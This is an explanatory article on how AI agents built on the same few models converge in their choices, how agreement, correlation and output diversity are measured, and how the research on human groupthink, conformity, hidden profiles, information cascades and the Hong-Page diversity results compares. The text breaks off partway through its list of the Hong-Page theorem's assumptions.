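# Groupthink, diversity loss and strategy convergence among AI agents, with and without communication

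## What it means for AI agents to converge, and how it is measured

An AI agent is a language model set up to make decisions or carry out a task, with its own prompt and context. Agents converge when their choices are more alike than those of independent choosers. Much of the long literature on convergence among people is about groupthink, the poor decisions that follow when members of a group strive for agreement. AI agents can also converge when they are not part of a group.

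Suppose a hundred companies, including a startup, a builder and a bank, each ask their own agent whether to compete on low cost or on a distinctive product. The agents can't message each other or see each other's recommendations. Nearly all recommend the distinctive product.

The hundred companies are a made-up example, but real models show the same leaning. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, put seven either-or questions of this kind to seven leading models and averaged each model's answers over 50 runs. On most questions, the averages leaned towards the same option: a distinctive product over low cost, helping workers with AI over replacing them, the long term over the short. Only the choice between exploring new markets and exploiting existing ones clearly divided the models. The researchers then varied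 the company that ChatGPT-5 was advising, over more than 15,000 trials. This context shifted the share of trend-following answers by only 11% on average, sometimes up and sometimes down.

### Why separate agents may be copies of one model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, word fragment). In pretraining, developers train it to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Customers normally get the finished model as it is. They then add software around it, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* as tools, memory and communication protocols. Two companies' agents can therefore have different names, instructions and tools but use the same model to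 make decisions.

Copies of one model can give different answers because the software draws each word at random from the model's probabilities. A setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how random the draw is. If the model gives word $w$ a score $z_w$, the probability of that word is proportional to $e^{z_w/T}$. If two words' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring word is about 7 times as likely as the other at $T=1$ and about 55 times as likely at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, its probability approaches 1. A higher temperature spreads the answers out, but every copy still draws from the same distribution, so the same words remain the most likely.

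Many AI agents are built on the same few model families. The usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar algorithms is algorithmic monoculture. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The exceptions were Chinese agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Each family contains several models, and 59% of deployed agents in the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combined more than one model. But the teams did this for reasons such as sending easy subtasks to a cheaper model, handling speech, or keeping an old model running because the prompts depended on it, rather than to get a second opinion on the main decision.

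### Influence and common causes

Choices become correlated either because one chooser affects another or because a common cause acts on both. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the difference with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have copied Joey. They may both be thrill-seekers who became friends through roller coasters, and either would have jumped alone. Or they may both have jumped because the bridge was collapsing, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did in November 1940. Restraining Joey would have affected Ian only if Ian was copying him.

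All three stories have counterparts among AI agents. Social influence is a change in one agent's choice caused by learning what others say or choose. Shared training is the counterpart of the thrill-seeking, since common data, methods or a common base model make agents alike before they meet. Shared information is the counterpart of the failing bridge, since the same prompt, signal, forecast or public record reaches many agents at once. These causes can overlap. For example, a public record that lists other agents' choices is both shared information and a channel of influence. Reid and colleagues' list of failure modes for organisations separates "monoculture collapse", where similar models share vulnerabilities, from "conformity bias", where agents reinforce each other's errors.

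A common cause can produce correlation without any contact. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) uses the example of jurors whom sunny weather makes lenient. One juror's "innocent" is evidence that the day is sunny, which makes it more likely that the next juror will also say "innocent", even though the two have not spoken. Once the weather and every other common cause are known, the correlation disappears, provided the jurors do not affect one another. Likewise, any correlation among isolated agents, which run separately and cannot see each other's choices, must come from something they have in common.

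Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot separate influence from unobserved similarity without strong assumptions, and the experiments that could separate them are hard to run on people. With AI agents, an experimenter can come closer to separating them by running the same models on the same task with and without communication. Researchers studying agents already working in a market, whose owners disclose little, must still rely on observational data.

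### The agreement rate and correlation

The simplest measure of convergence is the agreement rate, the probability that two randomly drawn agents give the same answer. If one agent gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$ and another with probability $q_a$, both give $a$ with probability $p_a q_a$. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, define the agreement rate as the sum of these products over all the answers:

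$$A = \sum_a p_a q_a$$

For two copies of one model with the same prompt, $q_a$ equals $p_a$. If each recommends the distinctive product 90% of the time, they agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If each chooses by tossing a fair coin, they still agree half the time. When Ballestero and colleagues asked for any city, colour or flower and offered no reward for matching, isolated copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, while people agreed 14% of the time.

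Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two draws are independent, which they are once the model and the prompt are fixed. So in what sense are isolated agents correlated? The correlation shows up across questions. Suppose both copies lean towards yes on one question and towards no on the next. Someone who knows only that the agents say yes half the time overall can then use one agent's answer to predict the other's. For yes-or-no questions, pairwise correlation is agreement corrected for chance. If $s$ is the overall share of yes answers, two unrelated agents would agree at the rate $A_0 = s^2 + (1-s)^2$, and

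$$r = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A$ is now the average agreement rate over the questions. The value is 0 when agents agree no more than their overall shares imply and 1 when they always agree.

This correction can hide convergence in the strategy case. If agents recommend the distinctive product to 90% of companies, regardless of the company, then $A = 0.82$ and $A_0 = 0.82$, so $r = 0$. The agents clearly converge, but the correlation is zero because the correction treats agreement from a constant shared preference as chance. The agreement rate includes the effect of that preference, but it also includes coincidental agreement.

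Papers do not all define correlation the same way, so a reported figure has to be checked against the paper's own definition. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) treats independent samples from one model as having zero correlation by construction, but it also reports a pre-discussion figure of about 0.97 on its correlation scale for a set of hard exam questions. The 0.97 is a rescaled agreement rate, not an ordinary correlation. It is high because the samples, though independent given the question, are nearly identical when the model strongly favours one answer, as it does here.

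### The effective number of independent agents

Correlation matters because a crowd of correlated agents carries less information than its headcount suggests. The derivation is short, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) sets it out for repeated answers from one model. Code each of $N$ agents' answers as 1 or 0, let each be 1 with probability $s$, and let every pair have correlation $r$. A single answer has variance $s(1-s)$. The variance of the total is the sum of $N$ such variances plus a covariance of $r\,s(1-s)$ for each of the $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

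$$\frac{s(1-s)\,[1+(N-1)r]}{N}$$

The average of $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent agents would have variance $s(1-s)/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

The factor in the denominator is the Kish design effect from survey statistics. It reflects the fact that a pollster learns less from interviewing ten people in one household than from interviewing ten strangers.

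| Correlation $r$ | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a fixed positive correlation $r$, the effective number of agents cannexceed $1/r$. With $r = 0.3$ the ceiling is 3.33, and a hundred agents nearly reach it. Even a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number of a hundred agents to about 50.

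The effective number is calculated to match the variance of an average, so it is a good guide to how much a pooled estimate will vary but a poor guide to how often a majority vote will be wrong. The accuracy of a vote depends on how the correlation arises, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows with a simple mixture. Suppose that all the agents copy one common answer with probability 0.3 and otherwise answer independently, which gives every pair a correlation of 0.3. If each agent is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 agents is right about 87% of the time, against 65% for three independent agents. The large group is almost always right when its members answer independently, and is no better than one agent when they copy.

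### Measuring diversity when answers are texts

When agents produce plans, essays or designs, two outputs almost never match word for word, so researchers measure how similar their meanings are. A model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare the lists in pairs. The average similarity over all pairs is a usable score on its own.

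The Vendi score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) turns the pairwise similarities into a count, so a score of 5 means that the collection is as diverse as five completely dissimilar items. It is calculated from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the $n \times n$ similarity matrix divided by $n$, where $n$ is the number of items. These eigenvalues add up to 1 and work roughly like the shares of the collection that belong to each distinct kind of item. The score is the exponential of their entropy, $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$. Ten identical plans score 1, ten wholly different plans score 10, and five copies each of two wholly different plans score 2.

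If similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for any other, the eigenvalues are the shares of the answers, and a variant called the order-2 score equals one divided by the agreement rate (counting each answer's match with itself). *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) reports an order-2 score of 12 for 73 AI-built websites, meaning they counted as 12 distinct designs. The count was 6 or 8 when it used design clusters, and as high as 16 when the comparison covered only the top part of each page. Because the count varies with the method, comparisons under one fixed method are more trustworthy than any single number.

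Agents can also give varied answers without making independent errors. On open-ended arithmetic problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that wrong answers were scattered over many different numbers, which raised measured diversity even though the agents were just as likely to fail on the same problems.

### When agreement is no sign of trouble

Accurate agents agree because they give the same correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of competent jurors, whose verdicts correlate because they all respond to whether the defendant committed the crime. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows how this agreement can mislead in practice. Two models that reason before answering seemed to have much higher correlation than the rest, but the difference vanished when the calculation treated items with correct and incorrect responses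 separately.

The usual remedy is to look only at mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on a standard collection of tests and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. That baseline may be too low, since nearly everyone finds some wrong answers plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore bases its baseline on how often models' wrong answers actually coincide. However, this makes errors common to all models part of the baseline, so they drop out of the result.

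Strategy questions have no answer key, so researchers can't exclude correct answers when they measure agreement. Romasanta and colleagues partly make up for this by varying the company and the order of the options. If the agents agreed because they had read each situation correctly, their advice should change with the company and stay the same when the options are swapped. Swapping the options cut the likelihood of ChatGPT-5's favoured answer by 19%, a larger effect than changing the company had. This is decent evidence against that explanation, though the study did not check whether the advice worked for any company.

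Sometimes agreement is also the goal. Drivers, for example, need to keep to the same side of the road, and it hardly matters which. Ballestero and colleagues show that in a pure coordination game, where two players win only by matching, the expected payoff equals the agreement rate. If the players win only by differing, it equals one minus the agreement rate. Two copies of a model at zero temperature with the same prompt would always win the matching game and always lose the other, whereas players who chose at random among ten options would win the differing game 90% of the time.

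The formula for the effective number of agents has no term for why they agree. At $r = 0.3$, a hundred agents are equivalent to about three independent ones, whether they persuaded one another, came out of the same training run or read the same forecast. The cause does matter for the remedy, because closing the message channel can only undo what messages did. If the agents were alike before they communicated, a company that keeps them apart and counts their votes separately may believe it has a hundred independent opinions when it still has about three.

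## Groupthink: how teams of people lose diversity by talking

Groupthink theory is about how people who start with different views or doubts give them up, or stop voicing them, when they meet. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, published the idea in 1971 and developed it in a 1972 book, which he revised in 1982. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, he had read about the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, and wondered how President Kennedy and his advisers could have accepted such a poor plan. In *Groupthink*, Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that the wish for it comes to "override realistic appraisal" of the alternatives. He ruled out stupidity as the explanation because the advisers included some of the ablest people in American government.

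### Janis's model

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) diagrams the model as a chain of causes that begins with seven conditions. Janis thought one of them, cohesion (the members' attachment to the group and one another), was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Four more are faults in how the group is set up: it has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a favoured option, it has no habit of working methodically, and its members share a background and an ideology. The last two concern the situation. The group faces an outside threat with little hope of finding a better option than the leader's, and its members' self-esteem is temporarily low, perhaps because they recently failed or every option seems immoral.

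These conditions make members seek agreement for its own sake. Janis argued that people who share responsibility for a stressful decision keep up one another's confidence, which open disagreement would undermine. He thought members hold back more because they have come to share the group's norms, often without noticing, than out of fear. Members of a cohesive group feel accepted, so they worry less about being punished for speaking out.

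Agreement-seeking then produces eight symptoms. Janis illustrated seven of them with the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which Fidel Castro's forces defeated about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles within three days.

| Symptom | Janis's evidence |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Kennedy's advisers believed they could keep the American role secret, even after news of the plan began to leak. |
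| Explaining away warnings | In the Vietnam War (Janis's example here), President Johnson's advisers decided after each setback that a little more bombing would work. |
| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright voiced his misgivings to the group at Kennedy's invitation. Kennedy then moved to the next item without asking for reactions. |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The group assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force and that his army was weak. |
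| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once and did not ask who else shared it. |
| Self-censorship | The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser, objected strongly in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in meetings. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely differing assumptions about the plan, which the meetings did not bring out. |
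| "Mindguards", who shield the group from bad news | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop pressing his objections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on those of three other officials. |

A group with these symptoms makes its decision badly in seven ways. It considers too few options and too few of its own objectives. It does not reconsider the risks of the option it prefers or the merits of those it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours whatever supports its preference, and makes no contingency plans. These failures make the decision less likely to succeed.

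Janis's main contrast case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and largely the same advisers learned that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. This time Kennedy invited outside experts, split the group into subgroups and stayed away from some meetings. The group chose a naval blockade over an air strike, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Since the people were mostly the same, Janis credited the change in procedure, and he later recommended such practices for groups in general.

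The two cases also differ in ways that fit the model badly. By 1962 Kennedy's group had a humiliating failure behind it and faced a far greater threat, and according to the model both conditions should have made groupthink more likely. The model holds only if better procedure outweighed them.

### How the model fared in tests

Philip Tetlock tested the model in 1979 by comparing leaders' public statements in Janis's groupthink cases with those in two successes, the Cuban missile crisis and the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a research review by Esser (1998), two of three predictions held. Leaders in the groupthink cases talked about the issues more simplistically and praised their own side more, but they did not criticise their opponents more. Public statements are weak evidence of what people said in private meetings, so none of the three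 results should count for much.

In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues examined ten decisions using a Q-sort, in which raters sort a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group. They based the ratings on books and articles about each decision. They then compared the results with the profile of an ideal groupthink case and confirmed how Janis had classified his seven original cases. But the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern, so decisions can turn out very badly without groupthink. They also estimated the causal links and found that faults in structure and procedure strongly predicted agreement-seeking, while cohesion and a stressful situation predicted it only weakly.

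Hindsight may explain some of this support. The writers of those books and articles knew how each decision had turned out. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn of a bad outcome infer that the process was bad. They also object that researchers mostly picked failures and then looked for symptoms of groupthink. Without a fair sample of successes, nobody can tell whether groups that decide well show the same symptoms just as often.

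Clark McCauley's 1989 re-analysis, which Esser also reviews, suggests that the conditions for groupthink do not cleanly separate groupthink cases from good decisions. McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions. The group decided quickly that it needed a tough military response, which he classed as groupthink, and then considered carefully what form the response should take. Using his own variant of Janis's list, he counted five of eight conditions at the Bay of Pigs and five in the second missile decision, Janis's model of a good process. He counted four for the Marshall Plan and only three for Pearl Harbor, a groupthink case.

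Experiments tested the role of cohesion most directly. To vary cohesion, researchers formed groups of friends or strangers, told members that their personalities matched, or had them wear group labels. Several experiments found no effect. In an experiment by Carrie Leana, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what the theory predicted. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, though there were some signs that cohesion was harmful in large groups when it came from members liking one another.

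The evidence on leadership supported the groupthink model better. In most of the experiments, groups whose leaders pushed a solution proposed fewer alternatives or used fewer facts. Aldag and Fuller point out that this is almost true by definition, since a leader who discourages alternatives will hear few of them. In a broader test in 2000, Won-Woo Park examined 23 of the model's predictions and found support for only two, while seven relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction (described in Aldag 2022, *Groupthink*).

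In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), Robert Baron accepted that groups suppress dissent and overestimate how far they agree, but argued that ordinary groups do this without Janis's conditions, and that those conditions often do not make the symptoms worse. Baron proposed milder conditions: members identify with the group, the group has a clear norm, and members doubt their ability to judge the matter alone. If he is right, the symptoms do little to explain why some groups fail disastrously, because groups that do well have them too.

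The historical evidence about the Bay of Pigs has also changed. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) introduces a set of articles in which Roderick Kramer suggests that the wish to keep political power can drive such decisions. Declassified documents and memoirs support this view. Kennedy seems to have judged his options largely by the political damage they might cause. If so, his advisers' silence may have mattered less than Janis thought.

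### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that the experiments never created groupthink. Students solving a hypothetical staffing problem do not face a threat like war, and friends are not necessarily a group in Janis's sense. Marlene Turner and colleagues argued in 1992 that cohesion should mean a shared identity as a group, and they tried to create one by having members discuss their similarities and wear a group label. To create a threat, they warned some groups that trainees would watch a video of the session if it went badly. Groups with high cohesion and high threat made poor decisions, as Janis would predict. When the researchers gave such groups a distraction to blame for poor performance, their decisions improved. But groups with low cohesion and low threat also did poorly, which the original model does not explain.

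Researchers also disagree about what would count as a failure of the model. Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three readings of it. On the strict reading, groupthink occurs only when all the conditions are present. On the additive reading, it grows with each condition. On the liberal reading, the result depends on the particular conditions in each case. They conclude that the evidence fits only the liberal reading. The theory survives on that reading, but almost any result is compatible with it.

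Studies of real decisions offer a better defence of Janis's theory. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises for the decision-making defects Janis had described, and found that crises with more defects ended worse for the United States. *Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) found that faulty decision-making was associated with leaders who weren't impartial, unmethodical procedures and pressure towards uniformity, but not with similar backgrounds or a recent failure. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) found that outcomes were related to a group's structure and how it handled information, but that the situation hardly mattered.

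These studies support a narrower theory than Janis's. They support the roles he gave to leadership and procedure, but largely not those he gave to cohesion and stress. The evidence on similarity among members is split; McCauley counted it among the best predictors of groupthink. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, notes that researchers have adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables. Aldag, one of the model's harshest critics, doesn't object to using "groupthink" simply to mean too much agreement-seeking, but he adds that psychologists had good evidence of that before Janis.

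### Conformity

The best-known evidence is Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch showed a group of people a line and asked which of three other lines had the same length. Only one person was a real subject. The rest worked for Asch and, on certain trials, all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the subject's turn. According to *The power of social influence*, a recent replication, subjects followed the wrong majority about 35% of the time on average, although people judging alone almost never made such errors. In the replication, which had 210 subjects, the rate was 33%, and 25% when subjects earned money for correct answers.

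About a quarter of Asch's subjects never conformed. In variations of the experiment, conformity fell by about three quarters when one ally answered correctly, and it also fell sharply when subjects could write their answers privately. Both results suggest that many subjects knew the right answer but did not want to stand alone.

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955) distinguished normative influence, where people conform to meet others' expectations, from informational influence, where they treat others' answers as evidence about the world. When Deutsch and Gerard seated subjects in private booths and made their answers anonymous, errors fell but did not disappear. When the researchers promised a prize to the most accurate groups, errors rose, even though conforming to a wrong answer could only hurt the group's chances.

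McCauley's re-analysis found both kinds of agreement in Janis's cases. In the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, some members went along in public without being convinced, whereas in the other groupthink decisions they came to believe what the group believed. A secret ballot could recover the diversity of views in a group whose members merely comply, but not in one whose members have been persuaded, because they no longer hold different views.

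### Hidden profiles

A group can also lose information when its members are under no pressure and are all trying to help. Suppose four people must choose between two candidates. Candidate A has eight strengths and four weaknesses, and candidate B has four of each, so A is better. But each member knows all four of A's weaknesses and only two of its strengths, with no overlap between members. Each also knows all of B's strengths and just one of its weaknesses, so everyone arrives preferring B. This is called a hidden profile, a situation in which members can find the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows.

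Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) ran such an experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each member had a partial set that favoured another candidate, only 24% did, although the members of each group together had all the same information. Discussion did almost nothing to correct the students' initial preferences.

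Part of the reason is arithmetic. Stasser and Titus later proposed that if each member mentions any fact he or she knows with probability $p$, then a fact that $n$ members know comes up with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each member independently has a probability $p = 0.3$ of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four members know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance. The discussion therefore tends to go over what everyone already knew, which confirms members' first impressions.

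Even when the members of a group share all their facts, they may not change their minds. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt showed in 2003 that people who received all the facts still tended to stick with their initial preference, because they gave more credit to facts that supported it.

The effect has held up far better than Janis's model. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. But experimenters design these tasks so that first impressions mislead, and the figure doesn't measure how often groups face such cases.

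### Information cascades

People who do not talk can still lose information by watching one another choose. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992), describes how this happens, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. In the model, people choose one at a time between two options, one of which is right. Each person has a private signal, such as a tip or a test result, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

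Suppose options A and B are equally likely at the start, and each signal is right two times in three, independently of the others. A signal for A then doubles the odds on A, and a signal for B halves them.

1. The first person follows his or her signal, so everyone can infer it from the choice.
2. The second person does the same if the signals match. If they conflict, the odds are even. Assume that people in this position follow their own signal, so the second choice also reveals a signal.
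3. If the first two both chose A, their signals put the odds on A at 4 to 1. A third person with a signal for B halves this to 2 to 1 and still chooses A.
4. The third person would have chosen A with either signal, so the choice reveals nothing. The fourth person is in exactly the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

In an information cascade, if the first two people make the same choice, everyone from the third person on is right to ignore their own signal, given what they know, and the group learns nothing more. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

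The chance that a pair of signals is right is $4/9$, the chance that both are wrong is $1/9$, and otherwise the pair cancels out. The cascade that eventually forms is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{4/9}{4/9+1/9} = \frac{4}{5}$$

After ten people have chosen, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun. Later choosers are right about 80% of the time, however long the line is. A majority vote among five people acting on their own signals would be right about as often (79%), and a majority vote among 101 would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

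Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this model in 1997 with signals of the same accuracy, which subjects got by drawing balls from an urn. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which they could have, some of them on the wrong option. The influence here is purely informational. Each person's choice is reasonable, and nobody needs a wish to belong. Cascades can go wrong because people see earlier choices but not the signals behind them. If they could see the signals too, the hundredth person would have a hundred signals to go on.

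### Can influence make a crowd more accurate?

The average of many people's estimates is often surprisingly accurate, because individual errors partly cancel out. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues studied what happens to this accuracy when people see one another's answers. They asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, some saw the average of their group of twelve, some saw every member's answer, and some saw neither.

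When the students had social information, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not shrink to match. The range of answers often narrowed so much that the truth lay near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident. An outsider asking the group for advice would have found them confident and in close agreement, though neither was a sign of accuracy.

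Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) replied with a larger experiment in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. Their 1,360 participants made estimates online, in groups of 40. In groups where everyone saw the average answer of four others and all members were equally well connected, the estimates also converged, but the average moved closer to the truth. This happened because people whose first estimates were more accurate tended to revise them less, and so pulled the others towards them.

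In a made-up example, the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 160 and 190, which average 150. The first person is confident and keeps their guess. The second and third people each move halfway towards the average of the other two guesses, to 152.5 and 160. The new average is 137.5, which is closer to the truth, and the range has shrunk from 90 to 60.

The improvement depended on who could influence whom. Becker and colleagues also ran groups in which everyone saw only the answers of one central person. The average in these groups moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not this made it more accurate. This resembles the finding on directive leaders, except that the central person didn't need to promote a view.

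Influence reduced diversity in both experiments, but the results differ on whether accuracy suffers. Becker and colleagues found that it need not, provided that better-informed members change their answers less than the rest and no badly informed member has too much influence. Many of Asch's subjects abandoned correct answers, which shows how easily the first condition can fail.

### Groups compared with people working alone

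Measuring what a group loses by talking requires an estimate of what the same people would have done without it. In the 1950s, brainstorming researchers got this estimate from the nominal group, a set of people who work alone and whose results the researcher pools. The researcher counts each idea once, however many people had it, and compares the total with the total from a group of the same size whose members met.

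Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987) reviewed 22 such comparisons in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*. In 18 of them the nominal groups produced more ideas, the reverse of what advocates of brainstorming had claimed. The other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

Diehl and Stroebe then tested three explanations: members might fear criticism, leave the work to others, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. The first two had only small effects, and waiting to speak caused most of the loss. To isolate the effect of waiting, the researchers put people in separate rooms with lights that showed when another member was talking. Those who had to wait for the others to finish produced roughly half as many ideas as those who could speak at any time, even when they could not hear the others.

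The label "groupthink" can mislead, because an interacting group can produce fewer distinct ideas than a nominal group (people working alone whose ideas are pooled) even when nobody has conformed. But people do seem to converge somewhat, beyond the effect of waiting for their turn to speak. Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith (2011) had people exchange ideas by typing, which largely removes the need to take turns, and found that they still explored fewer kinds of idea than people working alone.

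The nominal group also shows that all of this research assumes members differ before they interact. Schlesinger had his objections before the meeting, Stasser and Titus gave each student different facts, and the cascade model defines the signals as independent. Interaction then suppresses these differences, so the loss appears as a gap between the group and its members working alone.

If the members start out the same, that gap can disappear even though the group is just as likely to be wrong. If the 101 people in the cascade example all had copies of one signal, they would be right 67% of the time whether they watched one another choose or voted separately.

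## The Hong-Page results: what diversity is worth to a group

How much a group gains from having different members depends on how it combines their work. Members may build on one another's solutions, average their estimates or take a vote. The best-known formal argument for diversity, Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), concerns the first case. Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and can hire either 20 of the highest scorers or 20 applicants at random. They describe conditions under which the random team does better, or, in their phrase, "diversity trumps ability".

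Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean differences in how people picture a problem and look for solutions. These differences may or may not go along with differences in race, gender or background.

### How the model works

The model has a set of possible solutions, such as engine designs, and a function $V$ that gives each one a value, such as its efficiency. A problem-solver is a search rule. It starts from some solution, checks the alternatives within its reach and moves whenever it finds a better one. It stops when it finds none. This stopping point is a local peak for that rule, though better solutions may exist beyond its reach. A solver's ability is the average value of its stopping points over all possible starting points.

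In a group, the solvers can work as a relay. Each one searches until it gets stuck, then passes its solution to the next, and they keep taking turns until nobody can improve it. The group can therefore get stuck only at a solution that is a local peak for every member.

In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) gives an example with four solutions and three searchers, small enough to check by hand.

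| Start | Value | Searcher 1 stops at | Searcher 2 stops at | Searcher 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all four starts are equally likely, searcher 1 is the best, with an average of 0.75. Searchers 2 and 3 each average about 0.69. Two copies of searcher 1 still average 0.75, because the second copy gets stuck at b too. But searchers 1 and 2 together always reach d. From a, searcher 1 moves to b, searcher 2 moves on to c, and searcher 1 finishes at d.

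Searcher 3 is as able as searcher 2 but would add nothing to searcher 1, because searchers 1 and 3 both get stuck at b. How much a member adds to a group therefore depends on who else is in it.

In this example, searchers 2 and 3 together reach c from a, b or c, and d from d, which averages 0.81. Each is weaker than searcher 1, but they get stuck at different points, and together they beat any number of copies of searcher 1. Romaniega is therefore wrong to claim that no group can beat searcher 1 without including it.

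### The simulation

Hong and Page tested the idea on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A search rule was an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A searcher with the rule (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when all three checks fail. There are $12 \times 11 \times 10 = 1{,}320$ such rules. Hong and Page scored them all and compared a relay of the ten best with a relay of ten random ones. They also tried groups of 20 and step lengths of up to 20. These are their averages over 50 runs:

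| Group size | Longest step | Score, best | Score, random | Diversity, best | Diversity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The diversity figure is the share of positions in which two members' lists differ, averaged over all pairs.

The random groups won every comparison, but by at most three points. Picking the best individuals could also gain only a few points, because in a typical run with steps of up to 12, the best of the 1,320 rules scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. Working in a group added six points for the best ten and nine for the random ten.

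The reason is easiest to see in data from a critic. The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, reran the simulation with steps of up to 20 and printed the members of two groups. Her ten best rules use only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, while her ten random rules use 19. A group whose rules contain $m$ different step lengths gets stuck at a point only if that point is higher than the $m$ points it can check. On a random landscape, the chance of this is

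$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

A single searcher with three step lengths therefore gets stuck at a quarter of all points. A group with 10 step lengths gets stuck at about 9% of points, and a group with 19 at 5%. The 9% is approximate for the best group, because its rules suit that particular landscape. The best rules resemble one another because they rely on the same features of the landscape, so a group that uses them has more places to get stuck.

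### The theorem and its proof

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the simulation. Its assumptions, including some that they left implicit, are these:

1. There are finitely many solutions, exactly one of them, $x^*$, is the best, and all solvers value solutions in the same way.
2. No two solutions have the same value. (Thompson added this condition.)
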